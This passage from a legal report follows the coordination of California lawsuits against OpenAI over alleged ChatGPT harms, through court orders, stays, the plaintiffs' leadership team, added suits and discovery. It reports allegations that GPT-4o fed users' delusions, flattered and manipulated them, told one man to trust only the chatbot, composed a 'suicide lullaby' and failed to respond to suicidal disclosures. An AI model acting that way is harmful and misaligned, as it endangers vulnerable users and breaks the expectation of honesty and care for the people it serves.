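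*McGhan* is less helpful to the Raines. Some lawyers in the implant litigation complained that coordination would penalize those who had worked fastest by making them wait for everyone else. Froehlich accepted that some cases might be delayed, but called this a "modest price to pay" for efficiency in most cases. He added that the coordinating judge could still give particular cases a separate trial.

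The petitioners also presented a statement about the facts of the Ford case as a general test. They cited the ruling for the idea that adding cases is appropriate "where there is no risk" that new lawyers will question the same witnesses again. The court had written that there was no such risk in Ford's litigation, because a stay had halted the coordinated suits since April 2016.

The petitioners' argument about court calendars was weak for only eight suits. They said that each would need its own schedule, status conferences, motion hearings, settlement conference and trial. But Los Angeles and San Francisco had only four suits each, and the petitioners' own lawyers had chosen to divide the November filings between the two counties. The argument depended on the suits still to come, which the lawyers expected to file in various counties on behalf of California residents.

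### Consistent rulings and settlement

The risk of inconsistent rulings was the petitioners' best argument. They wrote that no product liability suit over a chatbot had ever gone to trial and that appellate courts had said very little about such claims. They expected OpenAI to seek dismissal of every suit on the same grounds, probably including free speech, followed by disputes over expert testimony and requests for judgment without a trial. A judge in Los Angeles and a judge in San Francisco could easily disagree on these new questions, and appeals from the two courts would go to different appellate districts. The risk was real, but the lawyers overstated it when they called conflicting rulings "virtually inevitable."

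Coordination can prevent conflicts only between state courts. The petitioners noted that the country's other chatbot product liability suits were all in federal courts outside California. Six weeks later, a federal suit against OpenAI began in northern California over a killing in Connecticut. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him and trying to poison him.

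Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026, a judge allowed the federal suit to continue despite the state one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Two judges may reach different conclusions about the same man's conversations with ChatGPT, and the Judicial Council cannot prevent this.

Consistency can also work against plaintiffs, as it later did in the breast-implant suits. In *Artiglio v. Superior Court (McGhan Medical Corp.)*, Froehlich (1994) reviewed the coordinating judge's ruling against the plaintiffs' strict-liability claims. A second dispute from the coordinated proceeding reached the California Supreme Court, where Justice Werdegar (1998) wrote the majority opinion in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc*. The trial judge in that proceeding was O'Neill, who had originally refused to coordinate the suits.

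The California Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of 1,800 suits against Dow Chemical, according to The Gray Sheet's *Breast implant litigation*. The justices ruled six to one that the company owed the women who sued no duty over its silicone research for the implant maker Dow Corning, because it could not have foreseen physical harm. The ChatGPT petitioners did not discuss the risk that many of their clients could lose together if a coordination judge accepted an equally broad argument from OpenAI.

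The petitioners admitted that it was too early to judge the prospects of settlement. They wrote that mass torts almost always settle after a court has grouped the individual cases in some way, but they gave no examples or data. They also predicted that refusing coordination would make settlement harder, reasoning that coordinated parties have to draw up organized plans for mediation.

The Ford litigation suggests that grouping is not essential to resolving suits. By March 2017, about 254 of the 467 suits that Ford had asked to add had ended in settlement or dismissal, though Freeman had kept them out of the group. Bloomberg Law's *Ford Wins Appeal to Add Lemon Cases to Single Court* (2017) put the number left to join at about 200. At least 219 of the suits already in the group had settled by July 2016, but the appeal court said it did not know whether any of those would have settled without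 coordination. The Ford figures are a weak guide to what OpenAI might do, also because damages are far easier to estimate for a faulty car than for a suicide.

### Why OpenAI agreed and the Raines did not

Seven sets of plaintiffs proposed coordinating the ChatGPT cases, and OpenAI and Altman filed a brief in support. This agreement was unusual compared with the implant and Ford cases, where the companies wanted coordination and many plaintiffs resisted it. The opposition came from the Raines and from First County Bank, which sued in San Francisco on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate. Edelson represented both.

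The petitioners' suits could qualify for coordination without the Raine case because they were already in two counties. But leaving it out would have weakened the main benefit the petitioners claimed, since a different judge could have ruled first on the same questions about GPT-4o. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the others, which made an early ruling in their case more likely.

Neither side's reasons appear to be public. The motion judge recorded who supported and who opposed the petition but did not summarize their arguments. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) mentions "objections from one plaintiffs' lawyer" but does not explain them in its opening summary.

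The Raines likely opposed the petition partly because it would delay their case. An order granting it would halt their suit until a coordination trial judge took over, and that judge would then have to organize other suits that had barely started. By late November, OpenAI had already answered the Raines' complaint, and the two sides were arguing over documents.

Another possible reason for the objection is control. On its own, Edelson could decide which witnesses to question first and when to press for a trial. In a coordinated group, it would have to share a schedule and the plaintiffs' one challenge to the judge with the lawyers who represented most of the plaintiffs. No public information connects the Raines' objection to the Tech Justice Law Project's departure from their case.

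First County Bank could also argue that its case differs because a ChatGPT user killed Adams, whereas the other plaintiffs sue over harm to users themselves. Her estate may have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone outside the conversation, a question that does not arise in the original eight suits. Under *McGhan*, though, a court would usually coordinate the case first and separate it later if the difference proved important.

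Ford told Judge Elias that having all its cases before one judge would be more efficient and cheaper, and OpenAI probably supported the petition for the same reason. Its employees could testify once for all the suits, and it could make each legal argument to a single judge. OpenAI could also support the petition without admitting any of the allegations. It could agree that the suits shared important questions and still argue that each person's history explained what had happened to them, as it had already argued in its answer to the Raines.

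OpenAI may also have wanted to slow the Raines' case, which could continue while the petition was pending. OpenAI and Altman separately asked for a stay, with a hearing set for 19 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's order mentions this motion but not its grounds or which suits it covered. The motion is evidence that OpenAI wanted a pause, but companies often seek one simply to avoid work that a new judge may order them to repeat.

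### The December assignment and the January notices

Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) report in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the Judicial Council assigned a coordination motion judge in December and that the hearing was set for 30 January. The judge was Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court. He was assigned between 17 and 47 days after the petition, compared with the usual 30 to 60.

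Murphy then began receiving notices of related suits. The first, on 2 January, concerned First County Bank's case in San Francisco. Notices of *DeCruise*, in San Diego County, and *Gray*, in Los Angeles County, followed on 26 January. Notice of *Jacquez*, in Alameda County, came on 29 January, the day before the hearing.

The last three notices arrived after the deadline for written arguments on the petition, about 16 January, which left very little time for anyone to object to including those suits. But the notices also strengthened the petitioners' weakest argument, which concerned court calendars. The November petition had sought to put eight suits from two counties before one judge, and by the eve of the hearing the total had grown to twelve suits from four counties.

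The petitioners also emailed the court a spreadsheet listing a thirteenth suit, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy had no other information that anyone had given the formal notice the rules require.

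## 30 January to 3 February 2026: the order that joined twelve cases

Murphy heard the petition on Friday 30 January in Department 606 of the San Francisco Superior Court. He granted it that day, according to the Daily Journal, and signed a written order on Tuesday 3 February.

The San Francisco Superior Court's four-page order consists mostly of the names of cases and parties. Murphy ruled on the petition in two sentences. In the first, he granted it after reading the filings and hearing argument. In the second, he found the suits complex under Rule 3.400 and suitable for coordination under sections 404 and 404.1.

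Murphy gave no reasons for either finding. He did not go through the seven considerations in section 404.1 or cite *McGhan* or the Ford ruling. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the court found that the cases involve common questions of law and fact. That is a fair inference, because section 404 requires a common question, but Murphy did not identify one.

The order mentions the objection by the Raines and First County Bank in one sentence and does not answer it. Murphy may have thought the Raines' head start was too small to matter, or that other considerations outweighed it. It is also unclear whether he considered coordinating only the other ten suits. He may have followed *McGhan* and left any separation for later.

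The silence probably did not make the order much more vulnerable on appeal, since the appeal judges in *McGhan* and the Ford case decided the coordination question for themselves. The Raines and the bank had the usual 20 days to ask for a writ. Rule 3.505 of the California Rules of Court allows such a challenge in any appeal court that would ordinarily have jurisdiction, even if the motion judge has chosen a different one for later appeals.

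Murphy "designates" the First Appellate District as the reviewing court but only "recommends" San Francisco as the site, because he had the power to choose the appellate district but not the site. He had to choose a district because the suits came from three of them. San Francisco and Alameda counties are in the First, Los Angeles is in the Second and San Diego is in the Fourth. The families who sued in Los Angeles would now take any appeal to judges in San Francisco.

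He did not explain his choice of San Francisco either, and the petitioners' memorandum does not argue for any particular county. San Francisco and Los Angeles had five suits each, so he could not have chosen between them by number of suits. But OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and the Raine suit, the oldest of the twelve, was already there. Both are among the factors that a motion judge weighs.

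The order uses the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* instead of the petitioners' "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation." The new name does not mean a judge has ruled that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated proceeding, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

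### The twelve cases

| County | Case | Case number | How it came before Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | *Fox* (death of Joe Ceccanti) | 25STCV32379 | Petition |
| Los Angeles | *Shamblin* | 25STCV32382 | Petition |
| Los Angeles | *Madden* | 25STCV32383 | Petition |
| Los Angeles | *Brooks* | 25STCV32386 | Petition |
| Los Angeles | *Gray* | 26STCV00988 | Later notice |
| San Francisco | *Raine* | CGC-25-628528 | Petition |
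| San Francisco | *Lacey* | CGC-25-630808 | Petition |
| San Francisco | *Enneking* | CGC-25-630809 | Petition |
| San Francisco | *Irwin* | CGC-25-630811 | Petition |
| San Francisco | *First County Bank* | CGC-25-631477 | Later notice |
| San Diego | *DeCruise* | 26CU003118C | Later notice |
| Alameda | *Jacquez* | 26CV165635 | Later notice |

Suzanne Adams's estate filed *First County Bank* on 11 December 2025 over her killing by her son (Fortune, 2025). In *DeCruise*, Darian DeCruise, a college student from Georgia, alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was an "oracle" and pushed him into psychosis, according to Ars Technica. *Gray* is probably the suit described in *OpenAI Chatbot Coached Man To Suicide, Calif. Suit Claims* (Clough, 2026). That suit was filed on 12 January 2026 over the suicide of a Colorado man for whom ChatGPT had allegedly composed a "suicide lullaby." The order identifies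 *Jacquez* only by its name, county and case number.

DeCruise's account resembles those of Brooks and Irwin. Ars Technica reports that he started using ChatGPT in 2023 for athletic coaching, daily scripture passages and help with past trauma, and that the trouble began by April 2025. His suit therefore fits the petitioners' description of a shared problem with GPT-4o fairly well.

The bank's suit fits less well, partly because Adams was not the user. The petitioners had argued that all eight of their suits involved the same defendants, but the bank also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. Murphy listed four OpenAI companies and Altman as supporters of the petition and did not mention Microsoft, so the order does not show Microsoft's position on coordination.

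Murphy did not say whether the four later suits joined by agreement of all the parties or by his own order. Such agreement seems unlikely for at least the bank's suit, because the bank opposed the whole petition.

He declined to include a thirteenth suit, *Knowlton*, "at this time," because the petitioners' spreadsheet did not amount to formal notice. Under the California Rules of Court, a party reporting a related suit must submit a notice to the motion judge and the chair of the Judicial Council, and serve it on everyone who has appeared in the new suit or in those already under consideration.

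The notice requirement protects people in Knowlton's position, because coordination can move a suit to another county and pause it. OpenAI, a defendant in both *Knowlton* and the included suits, had the same duty to give notice as the petitioners.

Murphy wrote that the parties could raise *Knowlton* with the coordination trial judge. Under the rule reproduced in State Rules' *Chapter 4 · Parties and Actions*, that judge may decide a request to add a suit without a hearing if nobody files an objection in time. Until then, *Knowlton* was outside the order and its stay, so the court hearing it could proceed.

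*Knowlton* probably also explains why the Daily Journal counted 13 coordinated cases. The newspaper published its report on 2 February, after the hearing but before Murphy signed the order, so its reporter may have taken the number from the petitioners' list or from something Murphy said in court. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), published hours after the order, gives the correct total of twelve but describes them all as wrongful-death suits, although Madden, Brooks, Irwin and DeCruise are alive and suing for their own injuries.

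Murphy coordinated twelve cases, including the two objectors' suits, which he listed by name and number. On 12 March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) referred to an "initial batch of 10 actions." Leaving out the objectors' suits would give ten, and Mealey's may have been working from a later document.

### What the stay stopped

Murphy stayed all twelve suits until a coordination trial judge was assigned. Most of this would have happened anyway under the automatic stay in Rule 3.529, but Murphy also specified what the lawyers could and could not do during the stay.

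He barred the parties from filing discovery motions, so the plaintiffs could not ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over more documents or answer more questions. He also halted "further proceedings on pleading challenges," so OpenAI could not yet try to have claims thrown out on legal grounds, which defendants usually do through a demurrer.

One obligation remained for parties who had already begun discovery. If they disagreed about whether a response was adequate, their lawyers still had to "meet and confer in good faith," which means in practice talking or writing to each other to try to resolve the dispute without a judge. For example, if a family had asked OpenAI for its safety tests of GPT-4o and received only some of them, the lawyers would still have to discuss what was missing. If they could not agree, the family would have to wait for the trial judge before filing a motion.

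Murphy did not name the suits he meant, but *Raine* is the most likely. OpenAI had been demanding documents from the family since October, while *DeCruise* and *Jacquez* were at most weeks old. The exception let the Raines keep a little of their head start. It is the only part of the order that accounts for some suits being further along than others.

The order does not specifically address new document requests or new depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), but these presumably had to wait, because the stay covered everything except the duty to confer. Under the California Rules of Court, the home courts could still accept filings if the assigned judge received a copy. Rule 3.515 excludes time spent under a stay, so the delay would not count against the plaintiffs if OpenAI later asked a court to dismiss a suit for taking too long.

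The stay had no fixed end date, and it was slightly unclear what would end it. Murphy tied it to the assignment of a trial judge, but under Rule 3.529 the automatic stay continues until the trial judge directs otherwise. If the rule controls, assigning a judge would not by itself have restarted the suits.

Murphy canceled the 19 February hearing on OpenAI and Altman's request for a stay because he had granted the petition and paused every suit, which made the request moot. OpenAI had probably wanted the stay to keep the suits from moving ahead while he considered the petition.

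OpenAI therefore got a stay without having to justify one separately. To grant its motion, Murphy would have had to find that a stay would promote the ends of justice, and the Raines could have argued against it. The California Rules of Court also allow any party subject to such a stay to ask the judge to lift it after 30 days. But the stay also prevented OpenAI from filing a demurrer in any of the twelve suits.

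### What the Chief Justice still had to do

Murphy decided to coordinate the suits, and chose which ones to include and which appeal court would review them. Until then, the Judicial Council had only received the petition and assigned a motion judge. Some accounts nevertheless attribute Murphy's decision to the council. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the petition, announced that the council had "ordered the coordination of multiple lawsuits," and Mealey's wrote that the council had agreed to coordination.

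The petitioners had to send his order to the Chief Justice, who chairs the Judicial Council and could not reconsider whether the cases should be coordinated. Under Rule 3.540 of the California Rules of Court, once a motion judge grants a petition, the chair "must" either assign a trial judge or authorize the presiding judge of a court to do so.

The location was still undecided, because Murphy's recommendation was not binding. According to the Judicial Council of California's guide, the rules give the parties no formal say in where the trial judge will sit. They can state a preference in their papers on the petition or at the hearing, but by 3 February it was too late to do so.

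The guide's three-week estimate for assigning a trial judge would have put the assignment at about 24 February. On 3 March, Pinkston (2026) reported on a blockchain news site that the assignment was still expected "in coming days." If that was right, the stay had already lasted four weeks.

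## February to December 2026: a trial judge, a plaintiffs' leadership team and more cases

Ethan P. Schulman became coordination trial judge between 3 March, when the assignment was still pending, and 4 August, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported his first known order on who would lead the plaintiffs' side. The twelve suits therefore waited between four weeks and six months for a judge. Six months is unlikely because the plaintiffs' lawyers had to agree on a proposal and submit it before Schulman could approve it, and a new coordination trial judge must hold a first conference within 45 days.

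The assignment also decided where the suits would be heard. Murphy had only recommended San Francisco, and Schulman sits there.

Murphy's stay was a particular problem for First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate, because it prevented the bank from asking a judge to make OpenAI hand over chat records. The bank alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full record of ChatGPT's conversations with Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). Soelberg had posted several hours of videos of himself scrolling through his chats, but the public material includes no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself.

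A newer suit moved much faster. In April an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying she was in immediate danger from an ex-boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days Judge Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ruled that the man's account must stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. Her lawyer was Jay Edelson, whose firm also represents the bank. Urgency explains much of the difference in speed. Murphy could also have handled an emergency in the coordinated suits, but a family seeking evidence about a past death would have struggled to show one.

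### Who speaks for the plaintiffs

Schulman appointed four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. When many people sue over the same product, judges usually put a few of the plaintiffs' lawyers in charge of the shared work, so that the same engineer does not have to answer the same questions from every firm. This structure is common; the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Second Amended Pretrial Order No. 3* (2026), for example, provides for co-lead counsel and a steering committee in the lawsuits over a data breach at the health-payments company Change Healthcare.

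Co-lead counsel normally set the strategy on common questions, argue the main motions, question the defendants' witnesses and negotiate with the defense. Liaison counsel has the more administrative job of communicating with the court. Members of the steering committee take on large tasks such as reviewing documents, preparing expert witnesses and drafting briefs. Each family still has its own lawyer, who gathers evidence about the person harmed and advises on any settlement offer.

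One of the co-leads is Rachel Lanier, whose firm helped bring the Shamblins' suit. According to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, she recently co-led the trial team in *KGM v. Meta*, in which a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. That trial also came out of a California coordinated proceeding, so she has already helped persuade a jury under the same procedure that an online product's design injured someone.

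Neither her firm nor MLex names the lawyers in the other ten posts. Obvious candidates included the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which filed seven of the original eight suits, and Edelson PC, which filed the first.

It is unclear whether Edelson PC got a leadership post. The firm had opposed coordination, and its partnership with the Tech Justice Law Project had ended within three months. But MLex describes the leadership structure as jointly proposed, which suggests that Edelson accepted it or at least did not ask Schulman to appoint a rival team. Without a post, the firm would still represent the Raines and the bank, and those clients could refuse a settlement, but it would have much less say over which OpenAI employees to question first or how to answer OpenAI's legal arguments.

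Schulman approved the proposal but told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and to avoid unnecessary duplication and expense. He said he would restructure the team if they did not cooperate. Judges often give plaintiffs' lawyers such warnings, but Schulman had more reason than most, because two of the firms had already stopped working together and some of the plaintiffs had not wanted to be in the group.

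The size of the team may also have worried him, because it has eleven posts and the group had only 19 suits when Lanier's firm announced her appointment. The lawyers may have been preparing for many more cases, or may have created enough posts to satisfy every firm. The cost matters to the families because courts often let leadership lawyers collect payment for shared work from other plaintiffs' settlements or awards. The *Manual for Complex Litigation*, a guide for federal judges, advises courts to check that lead lawyers will charge reasonably and "fairly and adequately represent all of the parties on their side," in a passage quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

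### From 12 cases to 33

The group grew by seven suits between February and the announcement of Lanier's appointment, presumably in August, and then by another 14 to reach the 33 that The San Francisco Focal counted on 1 December. Two-thirds of the new suits therefore joined after Schulman had settled the leadership. Unless he changes it, firms that arrive later have to work under lawyers they had no part in choosing.

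Schulman has to approve each lawsuit added to the group, even one filed in San Francisco, so there can be more lawsuits against OpenAI in California than in the group.

Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective and has written a book on dependency, sued OpenAI on 6 May. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that he filed his 54-page complaint without a lawyer, as a case related to JCCP 5431. He had spent months approaching firms that represented other plaintiffs in the group, but says none took his case.

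Hebert alleges that GPT-4o harmed him between March and August 2025. He says that in May it gave him explicit instructions to lock himself down at home while he had a gun. He also alleges that he sent OpenAI four written notices about suicide between June and August and never received a reply. When he asked for his data, OpenAI allegedly acknowledged the request within 43 seconds but did not fulfill it for more than four months.

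Much of this concerns what OpenAI's staff did after the harm had begun, while the original suits focus on how the company designed and tested GPT-4o. To prove that part, Hebert would need records from customer support and from staff who handle data requests. He also claims intentional infliction of emotional distress, which none of the original eight sets of plaintiffs did. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant's conduct was outrageous and that the defendant intended to cause distress or recklessly ignored the risk, so this claim is harder to win than negligence.

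If Schulman adds Hebert's suit to the coordinated proceeding, the co-leads would be responsible for presenting common arguments on behalf of a man whom several plaintiffs' firms had apparently declined to represent. Hebert would have no lawyer of his own to object if they neglected the parts of his case that differ from the other cases.

On 14 October, Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) and its partner firms filed four more suits in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list them as *Gates*, *Works*, *Hill* and *Habib*, and say the organization had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts.

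Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Rabieh in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his son Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026 at age 15. Mathias had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence without being asked. In late March he told it he was having suicidal thoughts. According to the Focal's account of the complaint, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers.

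In its announcement of three of the October suits, Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI would find it harder to argue, as it did in the Raine case, that the user had shown risk factors for years before using ChatGPT. But much of the evidence about Mathias's life, including the police file, is in Lebanon, and OpenAI will presumably want to test it.

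His suit also makes it less clear that every case concerns the same product. Mathias's father says the damaging conversations took place over three months, which would put them in early 2026. Collins and colleagues report that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Mathias may therefore have used a later model, in which case evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in May 2024 would be less useful to his father. But eight sets of plaintiffs had sued by November 2025, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it was still unaware of the alleged danger to teenagers in early 2026.

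Mariah Hill and Garrett Works survived. They allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months and caused psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Their accounts resemble those of Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, so their cases fit the existing group more easily than Hebert's or Habib's. The trial firm McKool Smith and Tech Justice Law represent them. The three suits in the announcement also include an invasion of privacy claim, which was not in the original eight.

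Tech Justice Law expected its October suits to join JCCP 5431. *Habib* had joined by 1 December, according to the Focal, which calls Habib the group's first plaintiff from the Middle East.

### How Microsoft became a defendant

First County Bank's suit named Microsoft as a defendant on 11 December 2025, which none of the original eight suits had done. Microsoft became part of the coordinated proceeding when the suit joined it on 3 February. By August, MLex was describing the whole proceeding as litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft.

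The bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's launch despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. Collins and colleagues describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case over an AI chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to blame a chatbot for a homicide. The bank also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors.

Microsoft's alleged approval is central to the claim, because investors are not normally liable for injuries caused by a company's products. The bank will have to prove that Microsoft had some say over the release and knew about the shortened tests. OpenAI's files may help, but the bank will probably need Microsoft's own records too.

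Coordination does not make Microsoft a defendant in the other suits. Hebert, for example, sued only OpenAI companies and Altman. But Microsoft and OpenAI have to share the defendants' single challenge to a judge.

### Two estates, two courts

Coordination also left Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT at issue in two courts. He had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o before he and his mother died on 5 August 2025. The bank's suit in state court concerns the killing of his mother. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, sued over his suicide in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December.

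The two estates make similar allegations. The bank alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he could trust no one except ChatGPT. Lyons alleges that it told him that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to kill him. Both plaintiffs bring claims for strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, along with claims the dead person could have brought. OpenAI can blame Soelberg for killing Adams in the bank's suit, but his estate is the plaintiff in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

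On 10 March, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it while the state case went ahead. The company argued that a second case would waste court resources and split the dispute, Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Lyons replied that the cases were not parallel, Law360 reported on 25 March.

OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which comes from a 1976 US Supreme Court decision about water rights. The federal government had sued about 1,000 water users in federal court, although Colorado already had a state system for deciding everyone's rights to the same rivers. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the federal suit but stressed that federal courts have a strong duty to hear cases within their power, and that an overlapping state case does not usually excuse them from it.

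Federal courts in California consider eight factors when a party invokes the doctrine. They include which case came first, whether the federal court is inconvenient, whether two cases would produce piecemeal litigation, whether a party is shopping for a friendlier court, and whether the state case will resolve everything in the federal one. The last factor can be decisive, because a judge should not pause the federal case if there is substantial doubt that the state case will resolve it.

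Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg found such doubt and refused OpenAI's request in a five-page ruling on 13 April. He accepted that the two cases shared important facts and legal claims, and that the bank had also sued all the federal defendants. But he reasoned that a decision about Adams's death might not answer the questions about Soelberg's death.

Seeborg gave two examples, which Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes at length. On design, he said that whether the model encouraged delusions and violence toward others in a way that caused Adams's death was not "necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. (He called the model "GPT-o4.") On failure to warn, he said that OpenAI's liability depends on which risks it knew or should have known about, and that it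 might have known users could harm themselves without knowing they could attack someone else.

The second example is stronger. A jury in the state case could find that OpenAI had no reason to expect a user to kill a relative without deciding whether it should have warned users about suicide. The design claims overlap more, because both depend heavily on whether GPT-4o was too ready to agree with a delusional user. But even a full answer would not establish what caused each death.

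Seeborg found that none of the remaining factors favored a pause, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He noted that duplicate proceedings are common and that federal courts regularly handle product liability and negligence claims. He also rejected OpenAI's arguments that the second suit was forum shopping and could lead to double recovery, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Different law firms had filed the two suits for different estates, with Edelson representing the bank and Hagens Berman representing Lyons.

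He also said OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that a federal court must give way to a parallel state case. The doctrine allows this only in exceptional circumstances.

Seeborg's ruling does not conflict with Murphy's decision to put the bank's suit in the coordinated group, because they decided different questions. Murphy had to decide whether having one judge would promote the ends of justice, which it can do even if many questions in the suits must be answered separately. Seeborg had to decide whether the state case would dispose of the federal one. He treated harm to a third party as different from harm to a user, and that reasoning could help the bank if it ever asks Schulman to separate its suit.

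OpenAI now has to defend the same product over the same conversations in two courts. If it lost on a shared question at trial in one court, the other estate could ask its own judge to treat that question as settled, but OpenAI generally could not use a win against the other estate, which had not been a party to the first case.

### Other suits outside the group

The Judicial Council can coordinate only suits in California's state courts. People from other states or countries who want to sue OpenAI can often choose between those courts and a federal one. If they choose a California state court, OpenAI generally cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere, because California is OpenAI's home state. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have considerable control over whether a new case can come before Schulman.

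The largest set of federal cases concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The attacker killed five students and a teacher at a school after killing two relatives at home. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed separate complaints against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco's federal court. The families of seven other victims had sued in April, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

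The main accusation is that OpenAI flagged the attacker's account for violent content eight months earlier but did not tell the police. In the new complaints, the plaintiffs blame its public relations officials for overruling the safety team, which OpenAI denies. Like Adams's estate, they are suing over violence committed by someone else who used ChatGPT. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, filed the 30 cases in federal court, which kept them out of the kind of coordinated group he had opposed for the Raines. Bond does not report why he filed there.

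State and federal judges can still cooperate informally. In the social media addiction litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 9 Adjustments to Plaintiffs Leadership* appointed two co-leads from the California coordinated proceeding as liaisons between the federal and state plaintiffs. Schulman and the federal judges could not bind one another, but they could encourage similar links in the OpenAI cases, for example to keep lawyers from questioning the same witness twice.

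State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in a court in their own state. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite some of the same features as the families, including sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, and also object to the collection of children's data.

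Bernard and Hendrix point out that courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but no procedure allows one state judge to take charge of all of them.

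## What a single judge changes in discovery

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Coordination should save the most work at this stage, because one judge can have OpenAI hand over its files and make its employees available for questioning once for all the cases. But it can only save work on evidence that the cases share, and each plaintiff must also prove what happened to a particular person.

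### Evidence about GPT-4o and evidence about one user

Plaintiffs who blame GPT-4o for an injury need much the same material from OpenAI: safety test results, emails about when to launch, records of the memory feature's design and of the training that made the model so agreeable, and any warnings from staff. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that their trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race. He also expected to prove that the decision raised the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, so he will presumably want financial records too.

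The Raines' amended complaint made OpenAI's internal messages more important. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of that complaint, OpenAI's policy documents show that it removed suicide-prevention safeguards twice before Adam died, both times to increase user engagement. The summary describes this allegation as a change in legal theory, from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The policy documents can show that the safeguards were removed, but the Raines will probably need messages between the people who approved the removals to prove why. Other families suing over suicides could use the same messages, though they would be less useful to Allan Brooks, whose case is about delusions.

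The individual evidence includes chat logs, medical and school records, and what relatives, friends and doctors remember. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, wrote on the back of a painting that the "flourishing mind" suffers around people. His father says that "flourishing" and the related Greek term "eudaimonia" came up 32 times in three of his ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). The match suggests that the chats influenced him. To test that, lawyers would have to find out when he made the painting, whether he or ChatGPT used the words first, and what else he was reading. The answers would be of little use in any other plaintiff's case.

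Chat logs can also be evidence about the product. In the Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, Brooks says ChatGPT was useful for emails and work tasks for nearly two years before it changed without warning. If other users' logs show a similar change in the same weeks, his private chat history helps all of them. OpenAI also holds records about individual users that their families may never have seen, such as the scores its moderation software gave the users' messages.

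### Shared files and separate questionnaires

In a coordinated case, the lead lawyers normally send the defendant one set of document requests on behalf of all the plaintiffs. The defendant objects and the judge rules only once, and the documents go into a database that every plaintiff's lawyers can search. The petitioners expected terabytes of electronic records, according to their memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court's file.

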